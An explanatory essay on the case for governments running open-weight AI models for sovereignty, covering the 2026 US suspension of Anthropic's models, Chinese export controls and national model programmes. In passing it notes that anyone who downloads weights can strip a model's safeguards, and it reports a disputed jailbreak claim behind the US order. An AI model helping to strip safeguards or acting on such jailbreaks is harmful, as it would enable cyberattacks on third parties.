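# The sovereign AI argument for open-weight models

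## The argument and who makes it

Supporters of the sovereign AI argument for open-weight models hold that governments need AI models they can download and run on their own computers, because a foreign company that runs a model for them can withdraw it, raise its price or monitor its use. Sovereign AI here means a state's ability to decide which AI it uses, on what data and under whose law. The French company Mistral AI has built its business around the idea, and governments in Europe, India and the Gulf have adopted parts of it. The argument reached a much larger audience in June 2026, when the US government cut off worldwide access to the strongest models of the American company Anthropic, as Nolan (2026) reported in *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble*. Opponents respond with the misuse argument, that developers should withhold the weights of sufficiently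 capable models because publishing them helps attackers and nobody can take them back.

### A tax office with two chatbots

A language model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which determine how the model behaves. Running the trained model to get answers is called inference. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can do inference without further help from the developer.

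Suppose a tax office runs its website's chatbot through a foreign company's API, which lets the office's software use a model on the company's computers. When a taxpayer asks whether she can deduct the cost of a home office, her question, perhaps with details of her income, goes to the company's data centre, where the model generates an answer. The courts of the company's home country may be able to demand whatever it stores. The company can double the price, replace the model with one that answers differently, or close the account, and its government can order it to do so. If the chatbot misreads a rule, the office can reword the instructions it gives the model or buy whatever customisation the company offers, but it cannot change the weights directly. A model offered only in this way is called a closed model.

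Now suppose the office downloads an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download and run, and installs it on its own servers. The taxpayer's question stays on those servers, so the developer never learns that she asked it. The developer also can't switch the model off. The office's engineers can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new data such as tax rulings or text in a regional language. They can also remove its safeguards, the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, and so can anyone else who downloads it. In return, the office has to provide the hardware and staff and take responsibility for wrong answers. If it rents the servers from a foreign cloud company, it can still alter the model, but that company can switch the model off.

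France's tax administration already works in the second way. Tomasz Blanc, who runs its information systems, told a parliamentary inquiry under oath on 7 May 2026 that his staff run open language models on the administration's own graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing), in its own data centres (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 39*, 2026). The data never leave, the team can swap one model for another, and the system already powers the search engine on the public tax website. Blanc considered ChatGPT out of the question on sovereignty grounds.

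He also said he might one day add proprietary models such as Mistral's, provided he could switch back to open ones if the vendor's terms or the risks to sovereignty required it. The tax office's protection comes from having a copy of the weights on its own machines, which it can get either from a published model or through a private licence to install a closed one. Publication also removes the risk that a contract will lapse or a vendor will refuse to sell.

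"Open" also has more than one meaning. A fully open model comes with its training data, code and methods as well as its weights, so an outsider can check what went into it and, with enough money, rebuild it. The developer of an open-weight model may keep everything but the weights secret. *Open AI in the Wild* (Lee, Howison and colleagues, 2026) studied a large Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines and found the members split. Some purists would not call a model open source unless they could reproduce it from scratch. Pragmatists accepted any release they could use, and valued reliability, privacy and local control. The sovereign AI argument is a pragmatist's argument, since a tax office can keep its service running without knowing how the model was trained. But an office that worries about what a foreign developer trained into the model has more reason to side with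 the purists.

### Five premises, three conclusions

Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Foreign companies, or the governments above them, can withdraw access to closed models.
2. Nobody can withdraw weights that a state has already downloaded.
3. States are able to run those weights and adapt them.
4. Doing so gives a state control over data, language and public services, and that control matters.
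5. The gain outweighs the harm that misuse of published weights adds.

In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) states the first three premises in a single line: "a government that holds the weights commands the capability on its own terms". Grogan had the US government in mind, which had just barred Anthropic from government contracts as a supply-chain risk, so the worry about vendors extends to domestic ones. But the line skips a step between premise 2 and premise 3, because a government that holds the weights still needs chips, electricity and engineers to use them. Few public bodies are as well prepared as the French tax administration, which has 5,000 IT staff and began moving to free software some twenty years ago.

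Premise 2 is the safest of the five, but it covers only models a state has already downloaded. A state that loses access to new releases in 2026 will still have its 2026 model in 2029, though that model may be badly out of date by then. Downloading therefore protects much better against a sudden cutoff than against gradual obsolescence.

Premise 5 depends on marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models. Governments give this premise the least attention. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo by Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, written with the Carnegie Endowment around a June 2026 workshop, found that cyberattacks, biosecurity and rogue AI agents had not been central to sovereignty debates in many middle powers and emerging economies. Even the Anthropic episode, which concerned dangerous capabilities,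 mostly prompted alarm about an American "kill switch". Yet premises 2 and 5 both rest on the fact that published weights have no "undo button", as Lee and colleagues put it when summarising the safety literature. Nobody can recall the weights, which protects the tax office but also worries its critics.

How much premise 5 matters depends on the conclusion. The mildest conclusion is that states should *use* open weights. A tax office that downloads a model already on the internet gives attackers almost nothing they didn't already have, so this conclusion can rest on the first four premises even if the fifth is false. A stronger conclusion is that states should *fund* open weights. This also requires that too few good ones would appear otherwise, and it needs premise 5 whenever the funded model would be more capable than those already released. The strongest conclusion is that states should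 *oppose limits* on releasing weights. This covers models that don't exist yet, made by anyone, so it fails if premise 5 is false for those models. A government could consistently run existing open models in every ministry and still want developers to withhold the weights of future ones.

### Mistral and Meta

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's co-founder and chief executive, has argued for premise 1 for longer than most. At London Tech Week in June 2025, he warned of American firms "having the keys" to their models and said a country should be able to turn such systems on or off itself. The Next Web revisited his remarks a year later in *Mistral spent two years warning the US could switch off its rivals*.

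He gave a fuller version on 12 May 2026, under oath, to the same French inquiry that had heard Blanc. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he told the deputies that anyone who builds AI into essential services must make sure nobody can cut off their access, and that the danger was not theoretical. He considered it unthinkable to let an American model scan the French army's code. He also argued that models shape language and ethics, so a country that imports them imports other people's choices. He expects Europe to spend the equivalent of a tenth of its payroll on AI within three or four years, and he argued that if it buys from abroad, the money will pay for research elsewhere.

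The economic point is an argument for buying European models, including those with secret weights, and gives no reason to use a Chinese or American model that anyone can download. Mensch said openly that Mistral began by giving models away as a technique for decentralising the market and displacing established players. He said little about misuse. He accused an American competitor of marketing by fear and said Mistral's own models could find all the software flaws credited to Anthropic's Mythos. If they can, that is awkward for a company known for publishing weights, because others might use such models to find the flaws too.

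Mistral has a clear commercial interest in the argument. Mensch told the inquiry that the company was worth €12 billion, was aiming for €1 billion in revenue by the end of the year, and earned roughly a fifth of its software revenue from public bodies. It charges for hosting models and for installing its platform on customers' own machines. Its policy playbook, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, urges Europe to "drive demand for homegrown AI". After the Anthropic order, The Next Web reported that Mistral was in talks to raise about €3 billion at a valuation of €20 billion. This interest is a reason to check Mensch's claims against cases he did not choose, though it does not make him wrong about premise 1.

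Meta made an earlier version of the argument. It released the first of its Llama models in February 2023. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, and Daniel Ek, then chief executive of the music service Spotify, published a joint article in *The Economist* on why Europe should embrace open-source AI. They argued that open models spread power more widely, that Europe had plenty of developers ready to build on them, and that inconsistent regulation would make Europe miss the chance. Their position was close to the argument's strongest conclusion, opposition to limits. Both companies stood to gain from lighter rules, and Meta at the time wanted to train its models on Europeans' public posts. Because Meta earned its money from advertising, giving away weights cost it little and hurt rivals that sold access. Meta has since changed its strategy and withheld the weights of newer models.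 Governments that built on Llama keep their copies, which fits premise 2, but they depended on Meta for new ones.

### What governments have said

The European Commission set out its position on 3 June 2026, nine days before the order against Anthropic, in *European Tech Sovereignty, accompanied by an EU Open Source Strategy*. It supports the funding conclusion and wants to use the "power of open source to develop European alternatives" in digital infrastructure where Europe depends on others, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks to harness open source in its tech sovereignty strategy*. Open source appears to be a small part of its spending plans. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €2 billion over seven years for open source, which covers far more than AI models, compared with €120 billion for semiconductors, €200 billion for data centres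 and €100 billion for cloud, AI and very large computing sites. Most of these figures are targets for money the Commission hopes to mobilise, much of it private.

French officials talk more about control than about openness. General Marc Boget, who directs the digital agency of the police and gendarmerie, told the inquiry that sovereignty means only the French state can switch its own systems on or off. He cited the US Cloud Act, under which American courts can demand data from American providers, as a direct threat to the secrecy of investigations. His officers already use an AI system built in-house, and he plans to move them to one the armed forces ministry built on open-source components. Ukraine's acting digital minister, Oleksandr Bornyakov, comes closest to basing the sovereignty argument on open weights alone. In his foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026), he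 wrote that Ukraine had chosen to build its national model by adapting Google's open-weight Gemma because "sovereignty means owning the adaptation layer". The institute supports using and adapting open models but advises most governments against building their own from scratch, since such models soon fall behind.

The Indian government's IndiaAI Mission, a programme of 10,372 crore rupees (a little over $1 billion) for computing, models and safety work, aims to "ensure tech sovereignty". *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025) describes it alongside Bhashini, a public project that builds open language data and translation tools for India's many languages. India emphasises premise 4, particularly language. Independence from American suppliers is less evident, since one of the Mission's tenders for computing power included 1,050 of Google's AI chips.

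The Gulf states combine the two even more openly. The United Arab Emirates has backed the open-weight models Falcon and Jais, which was built for Arabic, while working with Microsoft on a "sovereign cloud" that keeps data and governance local. Saudi Arabia runs its Arabic model ALLaM on a government cloud alongside commercial tools from IBM. In practice, these governments have accepted the first two conclusions, use and funding, but have hedged on premise 1 by signing assurances with the American companies they might otherwise want to avoid.

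### Sovereignty as a matter of degree

The main conceptual objection is that no country can be fully sovereign in AI. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution and the Centre for European Policy Studies, bases this objection on the structure of the industry. AI depends on minerals, energy, chips, networks, data, models, applications and skilled people, and a few firms or countries control the choke points in several of these layers. In the report's ranking, EU member states between them lead in every layer except computing hardware, which model weights need to run. The report concludes that a state that tries to own every layer will fail, and may end up with protectionism, incompatible standards and idle data centres. It recommends "managed interdependence", which means mapping dependencies layer by layer, diversifying suppliers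 and writing portability into contracts. Brookings takes donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which sell much of what a sovereign programme would replace, but the report states that no donation influenced its findings.

Most supporters of open weights concede that open models do not bring full independence. In his opening statement to the inquiry, Mensch asked whether Europe could compete without depending on outsiders, answered "évidemment non" (obviously not), and described sovereignty as bargaining leverage. The five premises do not require full independence either, since they concern one layer, and control of one layer can be worth having. Chatham House judges that relying on foreign open models is significantly better for middle powers than relying on foreign proprietary ones, but still counts it as a dependence.

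Timing is part of the reason. An order that closes an API stops the tax office's chatbot the same day, whereas an export ban on chips leaves the installed ones running. The damage from the ban builds up over years, which is long enough to find another supplier. A state with a credible alternative also gets better terms in the deals it does sign. Blanc told the inquiry that his administration had regained the upper hand in negotiations with Oracle by avoiding features unique to the company's databases. His example concerns ordinary software, but the same should be true of any model the office can replace.

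The reply is limited because layers often come bundled. The Tony Blair Institute notes, for example, that Huawei has marketed the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek as part of its cloud service in South Africa and elsewhere in Africa. If a ministry takes the bundle, nobody can recall the model, but someone could still cut off the cloud service it runs on.

Singh and Sengupta, who both work for the consultancy Accenture but write in a personal capacity, have tried to put this trade-off into a formula. They imagine a planner who divides a budget among data (D), computing (C), control over models (M) and alignment with local norms (N). Each capacity runs from 0 to 1 and rises with spending at a diminishing rate. Control over models gets a bonus, θDC, when data and computing are both strong. A weighted average of the four is the sovereignty index, S. Separately, the planner picks a level of openness,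 O, from 0 (isolation) to 1 (fully networked). The aim is to maximise welfare:

W = αS + (1 − α) · g · ln(1 + kO) − λpO

Here α is the importance of sovereignty relative to the benefits of openness, g and k set the size and shape of those benefits, p is the exposure that each unit of openness brings, and λ is the planner's aversion to it. Setting the derivative with respect to O to zero gives the best level:

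O* = (1 − α)g / (λp) − 1/k

with any result below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. The authors conclude that the best choice is rarely either extreme. For India they recommend domestic inference for sensitive public services and fine-tuned models for fields such as health and farming, in preference to chasing a single frontier model, meaning one of the most capable at a given time.

The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on numbers the paper does not estimate. Modest changes in taste (α) or risk (λp) can produce the extremes that are supposed to be rare. With g = 1, k = 4, λp = 1 and α = 0.5, the best openness is 0.25. If α rises to 0.75, the best openness drops to zero, which is complete isolation. If α stays at 0.5 and λp falls to 0.4, it rises to 1, which is complete openness.

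The bigger problem for the open-weight question is that Singh and Sengupta put open models, foreign APIs, foreign cloud and joint research into the same variable, O, with the same exposure cost. The formula therefore doesn't distinguish between the tax office's two chatbots, even though the argument for downloading a model is that it exposes the office less. O is also missing from S, so a state that downloads a strong open model gains no control over models in the formula unless it spends money. Giving downloaded weights their own exposure cost and letting them raise M could fix both problems.

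Misuse would be harder to add to the formula, which has no term for it. A single planner who maximises one country's welfare would undercount misuse anyway, because much of the harm from a released model may fall on people in other countries.

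## What happened when governments restricted access to AI models

The clearest test of Premise 1, that foreign companies or their governments can withdraw closed models, came on 12 June 2026. The US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that day about its two newest and strongest models: Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5, which was limited to approved organisations. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the letter as an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign staff. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes it as a requirement to get a licence before supplying any foreign person, though the effect on customers abroad was the same.

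Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running. Customers who used Fable 5 through the big cloud platforms lost access at the same time, because the duty to comply fell on Anthropic, not the platforms. Ordinary plans for supplier failure had not allowed for a healthy supplier that had no power to restore the service.

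The stated reason was national security, and the letter gave no details. Three days later, Rozenshtein (2026) set out both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) had demonstrated a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that amounted to a working cyber weapon. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. According to the company, this turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find.

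The sovereignty argument doesn't depend on whether Sacks or Anthropic was right, because foreign governments had no say in either case. If Sacks was right, foreign customers lost a service because of a real danger they had not caused. If Anthropic was right, the cause was a misunderstanding or the company's long quarrel with the administration.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Rozenshtein considered the authority plausible, but export controls had not traditionally applied to foreigners using American software over the internet, and the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend them to remote access. This was the first time the government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model. Anthropic complied the same evening, before any court could have reviewed the order. So premise 1 doesn't require the government to have a clear legal power to cut customers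 off, only that the company will comply before contesting the order.

The US government lifted the restrictions in stages. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that "certain trusted partners" could regain access to Mythos 5 without a licence. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, quotes the letter, which exempted a list of named entities, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. The beneficiaries were major American firms and government agencies. On 30 June the Commerce Department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Fable 5 returned worldwide with tighter safeguards on 1 July, after customers had been without it for nineteen days.

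The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). This kind of restriction is less visible than a shutdown, because a foreign ministry that never receives a model does not lose a service it was already using.

European leaders objected to different things. The European Commission said that the controls "should not be discriminatory", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). An exemption for Europeans would have answered that complaint about unequal treatment. President Macron warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, which is premise 1. No exemption fully answers that warning, because whoever grants one can withdraw it. Mistral's chief executive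 had been giving the same warning for a year, and the order gave the company an example to cite. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on Europe, raised the more immediate objection that a measure meant to stop cyberattacks had taken a tool away from the people defending against them.

### China's draft controls

Four months later, Beijing proposed nearly the mirror image. On 16 October it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reported that the draft covers models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology, but exempts access through APIs.

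An order like the American one would shut down a tax office's chatbot if it ran through an API. The Chinese draft would let that chatbot keep running but restrict the supply of models that the office could install on its own servers. It leaves open the kind of access that proponents of sovereign AI want governments to avoid. The draft also suits the developers commercially, since they can charge for an API but earn nothing directly from a free download.

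It is unclear how many models the controls would cover. According to the state-run Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the whole draft adds 14 technologies to China's prohibited list and 26 to its restricted list, and companies could still export restricted technologies by following the rules. The bans it mentions cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive state data, and of agents that serve defence, core government work or critical information infrastructure. Companies rarely give such technology away anyway. The restricted list matters more for open weights, because officials could use it to approve some releases and block others. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country.

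China's list of controls on 23 AI technologies was still a proposal at the end of October. A separate requirement to register some technology transfers in advance had applied since 16 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026).

In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chinese authorities had spent the previous month discussing restrictions on overseas access to AI models with leading technology firms. In a speech that month, Xi Jinping called for openness and sharing in AI, but also for security and controllability. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concluded that Beijing wanted both and had not decided how to balance them. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, judged that China's most powerful models were unlikely to remain free to download.

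He may be right, but similar predictions have not come true so far. Webster notes that observers have speculated about a Chinese crackdown since DeepSeek's breakthrough in January 2025, yet the open releases have continued. The safest reading seems to be Catherine Thorbecke's in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026), that Beijing is not cutting off the supply now but is making clear that it can.

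### American measures against Chinese models

Governments that run Chinese weights also have to watch US policy. In July, reports that the United States might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models prompted industry letters defending them. Over the next few months there was talk of putting the developers on the Entity List, which would have restricted American companies' dealings with them. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that the government had not done so by mid-October and describes a narrower response of procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences against distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In early November, Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, still treated a ban as hypothetical and asked whether anyone could implement one.

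A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), published on 20 November, found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It compares them to the Huawei and ZTE equipment that small and rural phone carriers kept buying because it was cheap and worked. The headings of its recommendations call for building an American alternative, finding out which models are running where, and penalizing those who illicitly copy American models, but not for a general ban.

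The measure that may matter most to other countries is a US Commerce Department rule on chips, which doesn't mention model weights. Since 19 November, it has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A Chinese developer with less computing power will probably train weaker models, or release them later. Defences against distillation could have a similar effect if the House committee is right that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The chip rule could therefore delay the next free model for a ministry in Nairobi or Jakarta, even if neither the US nor China had restricted the model itself.

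### Weights in hand and weights to come

None of these measures affected copies of models that people had already downloaded, which is consistent with Premise 2. The June order barely tested that premise, however, because the weights of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had never left Anthropic's control. The rules governments have written are better evidence. The Biden administration's January 2025 export controls on model weights covered only closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Reddie notes that the controls excluded open-weight models because nobody can contain their distribution after publication. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that distribution can't be contained after publication but argues that controls can still work, though only at the right chokepoints.

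Governments can restrict access to open-weight models before they are downloaded, by controlling the chips, the decision to publish or the websites that distribute the files. Hugging Face, the best-known of those websites, is an American company. A state that waits for a crisis to download a model may find that it is no longer available. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep the weights on their own storage, with enough computing power to run them, since a government can close a distribution channel as easily as an API.

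How long a model stays useful to a country that already holds its weights depends on the task. A chatbot that explains tax deductions could use the same model for years if engineers kept giving it the new rules. Models for cyber defence become outdated faster because attackers get better models too. Woodward and Rogoyski think that an older model can still sort security logs, review code and decide which flaws to patch first, but they call it "a floor, not parity". Two months before the Chinese draft, they also warned, citing the Peterson Institute for International Economics, that countries treating Chinese open weights as insurance against American pressure would be in trouble if Beijing changed its mind, for instance after someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

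The cases therefore support premise 2 for models already in hand and give no assurance about the supply of new ones.

### How often, and how bad?

The cases show that access can be withdrawn, but not how often this will happen or how much harm it does. A government deciding what to spend on protection needs both numbers. Suppose a ministry pays €1 million a year to keep a local model on standby, and a cutoff would otherwise cost it €200,000 a day. A repeat of June's nineteen days would cost €3.8 million, so the standby pays for itself if the ministry expects such a cutoff at least once every four years or so. These figures are invented because nobody has published real ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had to stop in the middle of tasks, but don't estimate the cost. The loss was smaller than the value of Fable 5 because customers could use Anthropic's older models or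 a competitor's, though a broader order would leave them fewer alternatives.

One objection to expecting more restrictions is that the June export controls were an aberration, arising from a dispute between one administration and one company it disliked and lasting less than three weeks. Rozenshtein reported that the government had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and noted that a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. Woodward and Rogoyski concede that they are generalising from a single case, but argue that governments tend to reuse measures that have worked and that other changes around the time of the order suggest a pattern. A June executive order set up government review of frontier models before release, and other leading developers have reportedly accepted government approval of the customers for their most advanced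 systems.

Comments by American officials support the sovereign AI argument. One told Axios that the export controls had been "effective" in making Anthropic work with the administration, and officials who think the controls worked are likely to use them again. Still, the pattern so far points more towards screening customers in advance than towards sudden shutdowns. Stored weights help a state during a shutdown, but not if it fails the screening and never gets the strongest models.

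### Bargaining for access

The alternative remedy for that second problem is for governments to negotiate a guarantee from Washington of continued access to American frontier models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports attempts at the G7 to renegotiate a "trusted partners" scheme for cutting-edge AI. Unlike open weights, a guarantee could give a hospital or a cyber agency access to a model that its developer has chosen to keep closed. The promise would have to come from the US government, because a company's contract is little use when the law forces the company to break it.

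Critics of this approach argue that it deepens the dependence it is supposed to manage, because a guarantee encourages ministries to build more of their work on the foreign service, which makes the next threat to withdraw it more powerful. It also requires concessions. The United Arab Emirates accepted American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China in return for its AI partnership with the United States. Even allies may not believe each other's promises. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe paid for its own satellite system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance.

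Woodward and Rogoyski, who draw the GPS comparison, nevertheless recommend guarantees, as long as states don't rely on them alone. They want governments to negotiate published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation, exemptions for allies and remedies when access fails, much as countries do for energy and defence supplies. They also recommend that important organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, keep an open-weight model stored locally, and rehearse switching between them. If access were cut again as it was in June, these organisations would then have a weaker model instead of none.

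The combination addresses much of the critics' case. A ministry with a tested fallback has less to fear from a broken promise and can more easily refuse a bad deal. But, as critics worry, a small country may still have to give up Chinese technology, including Chinese open weights, to get the American guarantee. The United States has adopted part of the same policy. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, a week before the letter to Anthropic, directed US national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their own systems.

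## What national AI programmes have built on open weights

A downloaded model helps a state only if the state can run it, adapt it and get something useful from it, as premises 3 and 4 assume. The fullest record of governments that have tried is the *Sovereign AI Index*, which the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, launched in April 2026. The index excludes the United States and China. It includes a project only if a government has contributed money or resources through a documented instrument, such as a law, contract or grant. The project must also have an explicit national aim (security, the economy, or language and culture) and involve substantial spending on computing, models or data. Where budgets are public, the government must have contributed at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset.

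In January 2026 the index held 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions, including 50 language-model projects. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* (Chavez, 2026) reports that 40 of those 50 disclosed their method. Of these, 17 trained a model from scratch, 19 started from an open-weight base model (an existing model that others adapt), and 4 did both. The 23 projects that used a base model disclosed 36 uses in total, because some used more than one. Llama accounted for 14, Mistral's models for 7, Google's Gemma for 6 and Alibaba's Qwen for 5. Chavez also found that 43 of the 50 projects (86%) had released their weights or planned to. Six of those had only announced a release, so 74% of the projects had already released weights.

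By June the index had grown to 184 projects in 67 countries, about 63 of them model projects. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists 25 with a known base, and Llama appears in 14, the same number as in January. Llama, the most popular base, may therefore have stopped gaining users even before it became doubtful that new versions would follow.

These counts support a modest form of premise 3, that dozens of governments can get a model adapted or trained. They don't show whether anyone uses the resulting models, because CNAS labels a project "operational" once its services are at least partly available and doesn't record numbers of users or queries. The rules also exclude the simplest way of using open weights, which is to run an existing model without training a new one. The French tax administration does this, so its chatbot would probably not qualify as a model project.

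### Six national programmes

The programmes below differ in where they started and in how much foreign technology they still need.

| Programme | Starting point | What the country gained | What stayed foreign |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE: K2-Think | Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 | An open reasoning model from an Abu Dhabi university and the company G42 | Chinese base model, American chips |
| Saudi Arabia: ALLaM | Meta's Llama | An Arabic model on a government cloud | American base model and chips |
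| India: Sarvam and BharatGen | Own training, largely on Indian data | Models for Indian languages, with some use in health and education | Chips and part of the capital |
| Switzerland: Apertus | From scratch | A fully open model and a cantonal translation tool | American chips |
| South Korea: A.X K1 | From scratch | A large Korean model that anyone may reuse commercially | American chips |
| Bulgaria: BgGPT | Mistral's models | A Bulgarian-language model | French base model, American chips |

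The best evidence of practical use comes from the Swiss canton of Ticino, which fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents. The fine-tuned model beat Meta's Llama Scout at the task, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026). This gave the canton a better tool for text that it could not comfortably send abroad. But the result covers one task in one canton, and Llama Scout is also an open-weight model that Ticino could have run and fine-tuned itself. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for adapting a model to a narrow job than for training one from scratch.

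Woodward and Rogoyski report that India's government-supported Sarvam models are in use in health and education. This is evidence for premise 4, but without figures on patients, pupils or accuracy, it is hard to tell whether these uses are pilots or established services. Sarvam's commercial promise is to process citizens' speech in their own languages, on Indian servers and under Indian law.

A South Korean consortium led by SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters (individual weights), on 1,024 to 1,536 NVIDIA chips over about 73 days. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that its successor scored 84.2% on CLIcK, a test of Korean language and culture, and 78.4% on KMMLU, a set of Korean exam questions. These scores show that a middle power can train a competent model in its own language. A foreign open model might do as well after fine-tuning, so the scores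 alone don't show that training a new one was necessary.

Training from scratch doesn't guarantee local content either. A comparison published by Lawfare lists the UAE's Falcon models as trained from scratch, but mainly on English-language sources, and on Amazon's cloud. Taiwan's TAIDE started from Llama, was trained further on local data in traditional Chinese and English, and cost $7.4 million. Taiwan arguably got more of the benefit described in premise 4 from an American base model than the UAE got from a domestic one. Good local data is scarce, yet only 9% of the projects in the CNAS index involve building or sharing datasets.

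### The hardware to run a frontier open model

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, shows what premise 3 requires for the largest models. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and stores most of them at 4 bits, or half a byte, each. That suggests a file of 1.4 terabytes, which would fill the memory of ten 141-gigabyte chips.

The actual file is larger. The cloud company Hyperstack measured it at 1,561 gigabytes, which takes twelve such chips. The 4-bit format (MXFP4) adds a scaling factor for each group of 32 weights. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* also notes that several parts of the model, including the layers that relate words to one another, are not stored at 4 bits.

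The chips also need working memory for the text they are processing, which can take more space than the weights. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open models, reports that a single text of the maximum length takes about four times as much memory as the weights of its 7-billion-parameter model. In practice, 12 chips are therefore too few for Kimi K3. The recipe in *Kimi-K3* (2026) from vLLM, an open-source project whose software many organisations use to run models, calls for 16. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3* uses 32. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more for efficiency, a figure that applies to a busy service and is not the minimum.

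Newer chips hold more, and the model barely fits on one machine with eight of NVIDIA's B300s, according to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026). On 12 November 2026, Spheron (2026) was renting such a machine for $53.92 an hour, or about $472,000 a year. Sixty-four of the same chips would cost about $3.8 million a year. These are spot prices, which are lower because the provider can take the capacity back at short notice, so a ministry that wants guaranteed service would pay more. It would also need a second machine in case the first failed.

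Moonshot sells the same model through its API for $15 per million tokens of output (a token is a word or part of one). The cheapest machine's annual rent would buy about 31 billion tokens. If each answer took 2,000 tokens, including the model's reasoning, that would be some 43,000 answers a day, ignoring the smaller charge for input. An office that needs fewer answers pays more to run its own copy than to use the API, but the copy protects it against a cutoff.

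Almost any government can afford half a million dollars a year for chips, but chips are only part of the cost. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that national infrastructure for running models on sensitive work would cost tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars, plus single-digit millions for each fine-tuned model and tens of millions a year for testing and skilled staff. These are rough orders of magnitude, but they suggest that a poor country would struggle more with the surrounding institutions than with a single machine.

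Most public services don't need a model as large as Kimi K3. The 4-bit version of A.X K2 needs 370 gigabytes, less than a quarter of the size of Kimi K3's file. At 4 bits, a model with 70 billion parameters takes about 35 gigabytes and fits on one chip, and about two-thirds of the national models trained from scratch are smaller than that. But keeping up with the best open models is getting more expensive. Bulgaria's Discoverer supercomputing centre publishes instructions for running the earlier Kimi K2.5 on a single machine with eight 141-gigabyte chips (*Serving Kimi K2.5 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*), while Kimi K3 needs two of those machines.

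### Dependence that moves elsewhere

The index supports the objection about dependence on other layers, at least for hardware, since NVIDIA supplies the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects it covers. CNAS concludes that a government building a national data centre to escape American cloud companies has only shifted its exposure to another layer of American technology.

Buying chips from several suppliers, the usual response to dependence on one, helps less than it seems to. vLLM can run Kimi K3 on eight chips from NVIDIA's rival AMD, which would protect a ministry against an NVIDIA price rise or shortage. But AMD is also American, so one export order could stop sales by both companies.

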